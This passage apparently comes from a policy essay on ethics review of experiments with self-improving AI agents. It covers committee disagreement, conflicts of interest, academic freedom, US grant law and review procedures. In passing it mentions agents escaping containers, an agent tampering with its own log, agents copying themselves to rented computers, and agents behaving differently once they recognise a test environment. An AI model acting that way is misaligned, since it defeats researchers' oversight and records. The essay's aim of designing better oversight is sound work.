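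Nobody can say which committees were right. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 studies of research ethics review. None was a controlled trial of review procedures, and none of the 16 that discussed the quality or effectiveness of decisions defined those terms precisely. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, similarly found that the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs had never assessed how well the boards protect people.

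Committees would probably disagree more about self-improving agents than about medical studies. Medical reviewers can look up how often a treatment causes side effects, and US rules define minimal risk by comparison with daily life and routine examinations. Nobody knows how often agents get out of their containers, because nobody counts all the runs. If an escape would cause $1 million of damage, one reviewer might put the chance at one in a hundred and expect $10,000 of damage per run, another might put it at one in a million and expect $1, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

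Specialists have the same difficulty with systems they have studied closely. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that judgement in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR and Anthropic disagree about why a risk is low, a university committee with a two-page protocol is unlikely to settle a harder case.

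A university committee would normally have an easier question to answer, such as whether one agent can reach the internet from one container. Two competent reviewers should agree on the answer, but they could still disagree about whether internet access is acceptable. All 12 British committees knew how the parents would opt out, and they split over whether that was good enough. A rule for agents therefore has to specify the consequence of each fact, for example that an agent with open internet access needs approval from outside the university.

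Without such a rule, a team with partners at two universities could run its experiment wherever the committee was more lenient.

### What the university stands to gain

A university that refuses a project may lose the grant, including the share that pays for buildings and administration. It may also lose a well-known researcher to a competitor. Some universities try to keep these interests away from their IRBs. Four of the five IRBs GAO interviewed at universities and similar institutions exclude anyone responsible for bringing in research money.

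Members of an AI committee could also have ties to AI companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla checked the CVs of 135 AI faculty at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of those (58%) had received money from large technology companies. The share among all 135 could be anywhere from 36% to 74%, depending on the other 52. Counting broader ties such as internships and joint appointments, 32 of 33 faculty who worked on AI ethics had some financial connection to the industry.

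These figures are six years old and come from four leading universities, so they may be too high for a small college. Company funding doesn't prove that someone will judge badly, but it is common enough to make a committee without it difficult to staff. If 58% of the available experts have had such funding, a panel of three chosen at random has about a 7% chance of including none of them.

Asking members to declare their interests is necessary but not enough. GAO cites a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions in which, among those who reported having conflicts of interest, 20% did not always disclose them to the board and 25% had voted on a study despite a conflict.

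When review moves outside the university, it can become concentrated in a few commercial boards. GAO calls these boards "independent" because they do not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. Their share of the drug research in GAO's data rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards for the first time. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by interrupting research at universities and hospitals. Private equity firms bought and merged many of the independent boards, and by 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the research that independent boards reviewed.

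Speed is one reason for independent boards' success. Two of them told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two boards at research institutions reported about 18 weeks. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that pressure for profit or speed could weaken protection, and three thought for-profit boards might be more inclined to approve a client's study. Others pointed out that independent boards' staff are well trained and have more resources.

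In 2009, GAO tested the review system by inventing a medical device and sending a trial plan to three independent commercial boards. One board approved the plan and went out of business after the test became public. The test shows that a commercial board can fail badly, but it is weak evidence about whether commercial or university boards are worse, because GAO did not run the same test on university boards.

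Government inspectors are unlikely to notice a bad review board quickly. The United States has about 2,300 institutional review boards (IRBs). The Food and Drug Administration carried out an average of 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, and the Office for Human Research Protections aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. Even if each inspection covered a different board, only about 6% of boards would be inspected in a year.

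If universities had to get AI projects reviewed, companies would probably offer to do it. A company that charged for each review would want applicants to come back, and it might also sell them advice on their containers. GAO describes the same conflict of interest at commercial IRBs that also help clients design trials. Some boards respond by restricting contact between reviewers and the staff who sell these services.

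### Committees that protect the institution

A committee can also be too strict. People may blame it for a project that goes wrong after approval, but they rarely hear about a useful project it prevented. Some participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops said researchers see ethics committees as risk-averse and too concerned with their institution's reputation. The institute also cites cases of researchers abandoning projects because review was slow and inefficient.

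Delay can have the same effect as refusal. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports that 35 boards took from 0 to 139 days to reach a final decision on two studies that other boards had already approved. In *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, approval of a brain injury study took from one day to nearly a year, and the boards disagreed on whether the study was purely observational. Green and colleagues spent about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months on approval alone.

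After a delay that long, a team studying self-improving agents could find that the company had retired its model. A dangerous drug trial may need a slow review to protect patients, but a sandboxed coding agent rarely justifies a wait of several months.

A university could easily be too lenient with some projects and too cautious with others. A famous laboratory with a large grant might get its agent approved quickly, while a doctoral student who wanted to show that a donor's model cheats might wait all year. A committee that had to give reasons and meet a deadline would find it harder to treat them so differently.

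### Which remedies has anyone tested?

Shared panels have had the most use. In Britain, a health study that runs at several hospitals needs approval from only one ethics committee. Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health has expected a single board to review most of the multi-site studies it funds, and the Common Rule extended a similar requirement to other research in 2020. There was good reason for this change, since Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that review by several local boards was likely to be burdensome for such studies.

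A shared panel prevents sites from receiving contradictory decisions on the same study, but its decision can still be wrong. The 12 committees that split over the premature babies all belonged to one national system. GAO also reports that it is unclear how the American change will affect study participants.

For self-improving agents, a regional panel would also have the advantage of bringing in experts who do not work with the applicant. China's service centres already offer outside review to universities without a capable committee, though there are no published results. Universities elsewhere are used to similar arrangements. In 2021, about 46% of accredited institutions, excluding independent boards, sent more than a tenth of their studies to outside IRBs.

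Someone at the university would still have to check the experiment. Four boards at research institutions told GAO that they also review studies for other institutions, and none of them routinely visits those studies. A regional AI panel would have the same weakness unless each university had its own safety officer.

The evidence on outside members is mixed. IRBs must already include someone with no other tie to the institution, although that person doesn't have to attend every vote. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that 28 non-scientists on boards at the National Institutes of Health felt their colleagues listened to them. At academic health centres, non-scientists and members from outside the institution felt poorly prepared and not respected. These findings don't show whether such members changed any decisions. An AI committee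 would benefit from an outside security engineer as well as a member of the public, since the engineer could challenge a professor's claims about a sandbox.

Specialist staff can help by screening applications before a committee meets. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval* reports a British trial in which ethics officers read 100 applications in advance and found problems in 87. They found an average of 3.2 problems in the applications that committees later approved and 6.9 in those that committees rejected. The officers and committees therefore seem to have looked for similar problems, though this doesn't prove that either group found the most important ones. An engineer could screen protocols for agent experiments in the same way and return incomplete ones within a day or two.

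If committees published their decisions, they could learn from one another and outsiders could compare them. US biosafety committees now post their minutes, but it is too early to know whether this improves their judgement. Minutes may not be enough, since Trace and Kolstoe had the full minutes of the herbal exercise and still could not tell why some committees rejected the study while others gave a provisional opinion. A committee reviewing AI experiments should publish a short reason for each decision and leave out details that would help an attacker.

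Committees could also practise on shared cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute and its partners wrote six imaginary AI proposals for this purpose. Shared exercises in England have revealed a lot of inconsistency between committees, but there is no good evidence that they have reduced it.

The easiest remedy is to replace open-ended judgement with a short list of triggers for full review. Many British committees already use a checklist this way. For agents, the list could be the three questions behind the containment levels suggested earlier, which cover weights, outside access and human approval. Reviewers would probably disagree less about these questions than about whether a project is "high-risk".

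Reviewers can still disagree about how to apply a list. US rules specify which kinds of study qualify for quick review, yet the boards in Green and colleagues' study split, with 31 choosing full review and 10 choosing quick review. A list can also miss a new danger, so reviewers would need the power to send an unusual project to a full committee if they give a written reason.

No one seems to have tested such a list on self-improving agents, but a test would be cheap. Twenty universities could each have two reviewers read the same ten short protocols. Half the universities would use the list and the other half would rely on open judgement. The organisers could hide a serious flaw in some protocols, such as a log that the agent can edit, and count how many reviewers in each group found it. They could then compare the two groups on accuracy as well as consistency.

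## Does review before research violate academic freedom?

A committee could judge risk well and still have too much power over research. Academic freedom is the principle that scholars may choose their own questions and publish what they find, without punishment for their conclusions. In a long dispute over IRBs, some scholars have argued that this principle rules out most review before research begins.

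### Permission to ask a question

In *The New Censorship* (2004), the legal scholar Philip Hamburger compares IRBs to the book licensors of seventeenth-century England. The Star Chamber, a royal court, required people to get permission before they printed anything. Hamburger argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and the press, prohibits such licensing. Yet a professor who wanted to ask people about their political opinions had to apply to a committee first. He quotes the ethnographer Jack Katz, who pointed out that any other US resident had a right to ask such questions.

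The government usually gets universities to set up IRBs by making review a condition of research money, rather than by ordering them to do so. Hamburger calls this a soft kind of censorship, which few people resist because it appeals to their moral feelings. He accepts that the government may license conduct and products, such as new drugs, but says the IRB rules target speech because they define research partly by its aim of contributing to knowledge.

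The historian Zachary Schrag is more concerned with how the system spread. It began with medicine, and in 1966 the Surgeon General extended prior review to all research on people that the Public Health Service funded. When regulations followed in the 1970s, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led a protest. A federal official later recalled Pool's claim that four pages of rules were "about to lay waste to the First Amendment". IRBs went on to review interviews by sociologists and historians. The Common Rule did not explicitly exclude oral history, journalism and biography from its definition of research until 2017.

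*The Case against Ethics Review in the Social Sciences* (Schrag, 2011) sorts scholars' complaints into six arguments, including that committees impose silly restrictions, lack expertise and apply the wrong principles, and that review is "a solution in search of a problem". Schrag would rely more on professional codes. In IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill*, he points out that universities have censured scholars who broke such codes, which can be done without making researchers get permission in advance.

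The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) takes a more moderate position and does not want to abolish IRBs. According to Schrag's *New AAUP Report on IRB Rules* (2012), it warned about them as early as 1981. For *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013), an AAUP subcommittee reviewed 28 organisations' comments to the government on the rules. Researchers complained that they had to submit every interview question in advance and get approval for each change of procedure. Some IRBs had refused surveys because the questions might embarrass the adults who answered them. Relias Media's *Researchers need more approval discretion* reports that the AAUP would let researchers in the behavioural and social sciences decide for themselves that a study is exempt if the method poses minimal risk or consists only of freely chosen speech or writing.

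### Harm that nobody can measure

IRBs have a good answer to much of this criticism because an experiment can injure a person who never understood the danger. An experiment on a sandboxed coding agent involves no such person. A committee that reviewed it for downstream risk would ask what other people might do with the knowledge, much as the Star Chamber's licensors worried about a book's readers.

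The applicant would also struggle to win the argument, because nobody can show that a published scaffold will never speed up a dangerous project at some company.

Reviewers may disagree about what counts as harm. *"Beneficence" and Its Discontents* (Tapscott, 2025) argues that the social sciences, unlike medicine, have no shared account of ultimate benefits and harms, so reforming ethics review in those fields will not make it work. AI research has a similar problem, because a team may welcome faster AI progress while a reviewer considers it the main danger. If a university told its ethics committee to prevent "harm to society", members could reject a project because of their politics and call it a safety decision.

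The Common Rule's clause on long-range effects helps protect academic freedom. Under it, IRBs should not refuse a study because its findings might support a policy that members dislike.

The objection is weaker when a committee asks only about the experiment itself. Hamburger's most persuasive examples are conversations, but starting an agent that runs commands is more like the conduct he agrees the government may license.

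### What universities already accept

Defenders of prior review reply that freedom of inquiry has never covered every method. A US university with the broadest type of licence for radioactive material must have a radiation safety committee, and biologists need permission for some genetic experiments. Few physicists call radiation review censorship, because the committee checks shielding and doses regardless of which theory the results support.

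The AAUP itself defended funding conditions in a 2001 report, which Hamburger quotes. It argued that scholars have no right to federal money without promising to protect their subjects, and that since the government already judged a project's scientific value before paying for it, it could also ask whether the risks were reasonable. Hamburger replied that choosing which projects to fund is different from requiring everyone at a university to get permission for their research. He has a point, since the AAUP found in 2013 that most institutions required IRB approval for all non-exempt research on people, whoever paid for it. The AAUP attributed this to fear of lawsuits and dependence on federal money.

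Radiation safety is a good precedent for inspecting a sandbox, but not for refusing a project because AI is advancing too fast. An inspector can measure a radiation leak and test whether a sandbox can reach the internet, but cannot measure a paper's effect on AI progress.

### When the method is also the finding

These replies depend on distinguishing rules about how a team runs an experiment from rules about what it may conclude. In chemistry the distinction is usually clear, because a fume hood protects the chemist without changing the reaction. But a restriction on a self-improving agent can change the result or make the research question impossible to study.

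The sample NSF condition suggested earlier requires an agent's records to be kept outside its control. Read strictly, it would have prevented the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers from discovering that an agent would tamper with its log. A small change in wording would fix this by allowing the agent to edit one copy of the log as long as the team kept another outside the agent's control. The agent could still cheat, and the researchers would have an accurate record of what it did.

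Human approval can interfere in the same way. If a team wants to know what an agent becomes after 80 rounds without supervision, requiring a person to approve every edit changes the experiment. A closed sandbox would limit the damage the agent could cause without requiring anyone to approve its edits.

Internet access is a harder case. Suppose a team wants to know whether an agent would copy itself to rented computers and earn money to pay for them. The team could build an imitation internet with fake shops and servers, but an agent that recognised the imitation might behave differently. A ban on using the real internet would therefore limit what the team could find out. That limit seems acceptable because strangers would bear the risk of the real test, but a committee that imposed the ban should admit that it had restricted the research.

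Method and conclusion are hardest to separate when the team publishes, because the agent's code is both the apparatus and the result. Other researchers may need the code to check the paper. (How far the First Amendment protects published code is a separate dispute.) A committee could test a rule by asking whether the team could still study its question and publish either answer. A rule requiring a second log would pass this test, but a rule allowing the team to publish only reassuring results would not.

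### What a US funder may require

The First Amendment restricts governments, including public universities, so a private university can impose a review on its own staff that a federal agency could not. Three cases are especially important for federal research money.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a health department rule that barred family-planning clinics from using federal money to counsel patients about abortion. The Court reasoned that the government could choose which activities to pay for, and that the clinics could still discuss abortion in a separate programme with other money. But it added that universities are a traditional place for free expression, so vague or overly broad funding conditions on speech there could be unconstitutional.

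That remark helped Stanford a few months later. NIH had offered the university a contract to study an artificial heart device, but required the researchers to get approval before publishing preliminary findings. Stanford refused this term and lost the contract. In *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal district judge ruled that the term was unconstitutional. The judge considered its standards too vague, partly because officials could block findings that might harm the agency. Unlike the clinics in *Rust*, the researchers would also have had no separate setting where they could discuss the work freely. This was a trial court's decision, so other courts do not have to follow it.

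*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) concerned a funding condition that affected what organisations said about their own beliefs. Congress had required groups receiving money for HIV work to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement for the American groups that had sued. A funder may set the limits of the programme it pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

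An agency also has to treat different opinions fairly within a programme. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court let an arts agency consider standards of decency when choosing projects. But it warned that the agency could not turn its grants into a penalty on views it disliked, as the Ninth Circuit's *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) explains. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states.)

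Rules about conduct are easier to defend, even if they cover a whole university. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from a university if any part of the university denied military recruiters equal access. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what universities did, not what they said.

The predictions below follow from these cases, since no court is known to have ruled on a grant condition for self-improving agents.

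| Condition on an AI grant | Would it probably stand? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the funded agent in a sandbox | Yes | It sets the terms of work the government pays for |
| Tell the agency if the agent escapes | Yes | It requires a factual report on the funded work |
| Spend none of this programme's money on agents that retrain themselves | Yes | *Rust* lets the government choose which activities to fund |
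| Use one safety protocol for every agent experiment at the university | Probably | It regulates conduct, as in *FAIR*, unless it also limits publication |
| Get approval before publishing results | No | *Stanford* rejected a similar term |
| Declare that self-improving AI is dangerous | No | *Alliance for Open Society* bars requiring recipients to adopt a belief |
| Avoid conclusions that contradict government policy on AI | No | *Finley* bars penalties on disfavoured views |

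A requirement to withhold code is hard to place in this table. If the grant named a specific component in advance, such as a tool for breaking into computers, the agency would have a reasonable case for it. If an official could decide what to withhold after seeing the results, the requirement would look much more like the one Stanford refused.

### What the disputes of 2025 and 2026 added

Since 2025 many universities have worried more about losing their grants for political reasons than about the wording of grant conditions. Harvard is the best-known case. After it rejected the Trump administration's demands for changes to its governance and policies, the government cut its research funding, citing antisemitism on campus. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts were illegal retaliation. The ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, according to *Appeals court weighs judge's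 authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026).

The government appealed. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, said at the hearing on 5 October 2026 that there was "no First Amendment right to money". Velchik argued that the dispute belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation, not a refund. The three judges seemed sceptical of the government's argument, and one of them, Sandra Lynch, said, "There was no investigation." There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

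Velchik also said the government could cut off Harvard's funding over a violation as mundane as using lead paint or asbestos. His statement supports critics who fear that every new grant condition gives officials another excuse to withdraw funding. Officials could use a missing signature on a sandbox protocol in the same way.

Other cases have made it less clear which court can hear disputes over research funding. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025), the U.S. Supreme Court suspended a district court's judgments that had overturned NIH's termination of research grants. According to Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling NIH*, four justices thought a district court could hear the whole case and four thought it could hear none of it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought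 that district courts can hear challenges to an agency's policy but that disputes over terminated grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims.

The Ninth Circuit had to apply this ruling in *Thakur v. Trump*. In April 2025, NSF and two other agencies sent form letters ending grants at the University of California. NSF chose which grants to cancel partly through keyword searches, and those grants often contained words such as "equity" and "inclusion". Researchers sued, and a district judge ordered the agencies to reinstate the grants.

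In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld only part of that order. It kept the protection for researchers who had lost grants because of their perceived views on diversity or environmental justice, since the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment. Agencies may close a programme, but these had singled out particular viewpoints within existing programmes. Researchers who complained only that their termination letters gave no proper explanation lost their protection, because the district court probably had no power to hear that claim. Both findings are preliminary. They also give agencies a perverse incentive to leave terminations unexplained, because researchers may find these harder to challenge in a district court than terminations for which the agency admits a political reason.

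Agencies had also relied on a clause that let them end awards that no longer served their priorities. On 17 July 2026, a judge in Massachusetts ruled that they could not do this solely because of priorities they adopted after making the award. The ruling does not reinstate any funds, and agencies can still change their priorities for future awards, according to the National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026).

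The budget office's proposed grant rules would give agencies much of that power back. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* explains that agencies could end an award that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest", and that the recipient could not appeal to the agency. Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations* (2026) reports that senior political appointees would also review every discretionary grant before an agency issued it. If those appointees enforced an AI safety condition, researchers would have good reason to distrust it.

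The administration cut Harvard's money without needing a safety condition, so leaving such conditions out of grants would not protect a university from a hostile government. But a vague condition could have given the government's lawyers a better case. An agency should therefore impose a penalty only after the university has had a chance to respond and someone outside the agency has checked the facts, such as whether the agent had internet access that was forbidden.

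### Ways to reduce the burden

The AAUP noted in its 2013 report that governments normally list what they forbid and leave people free to do everything else. The IRB rules instead require approval for all research on human subjects outside a list of exemptions. A rule for self-improving agents should list the few features that require approval, such as open internet access, and should not define research by its aim of producing knowledge. Hamburger's complaint that the IRB rules target speech would be much weaker against this rule, because it would apply equally to a professor writing a paper and a student club building an agent for fun.

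Researchers could decide for themselves whether their project was on the list. Relias Media notes that a 1995 report for the US health department opposed letting investigators make a similar decision about human-subjects research. Letting them decide is less risky if the question is factual. A researcher may be too optimistic about whether a risk is minimal, but has less room for interpretation when asked if an agent can send email. The university could check a few answers at random.

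Notification, which NIH already accepts for some low-risk genetic work, is the lightest form of advance oversight. The containment scheme suggested earlier requires approval for a sandboxed agent whose edits take effect automatically. A university more concerned about academic freedom could require only notice and have its safety officer inspect the sandbox during the first week. A badly built sandbox might then run for several days before anyone found the flaw. That may be tolerable for a coding exercise, but not for an agent with access to strangers' computers. Schrag's preference for punishing misconduct afterwards has the same weakness, because censuring the researcher would not undo an attack on a hospital.

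When a project needs approval, a deadline can prevent indefinite delay. The FDA has 30 days to object after a company applies to test a new drug on people. If it does not object, the trial can begin once an IRB has also approved it. A university could give reviewers ten working days to object to an experiment with a sandboxed agent that retrains its own model. The ten days should start only when the application is complete, so that a team cannot get approval by submitting a vague proposal and waiting.

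An overworked committee might let every deadline pass. Schrag begins his 2011 article with an old warning from the sociologist Gresham Sykes that a review committee might become "a mere rubber stamp". The FDA has full-time reviewers, while most university committees rely on professors who have other duties. A missed deadline should therefore never count as approval for an agent with open internet access, and the university should publish how many projects start without a decision.

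Researchers also need a way to appeal. The AAUP found that the federal rules allowed universities to offer appeals against IRB decisions but did not require them to. Every organisation in its sample that mentioned appeals wanted them to be required. The Common Rule prevents university officials from approving a study that an IRB has rejected, so an appeal has to go to another qualified board. For AI projects, a panel at another university could hear appeals, with at least one member who has built agents.

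American film censorship law offers a useful model for such appeals. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require that films be submitted before showing only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to stop a film, and bore the burden of proof there. An AI committee could adopt a version of this rule without involving a court. It would have to name the specific danger in the experiment and the change that would remove it. If the appeal panel found that the committee had not done this, the researcher could start.
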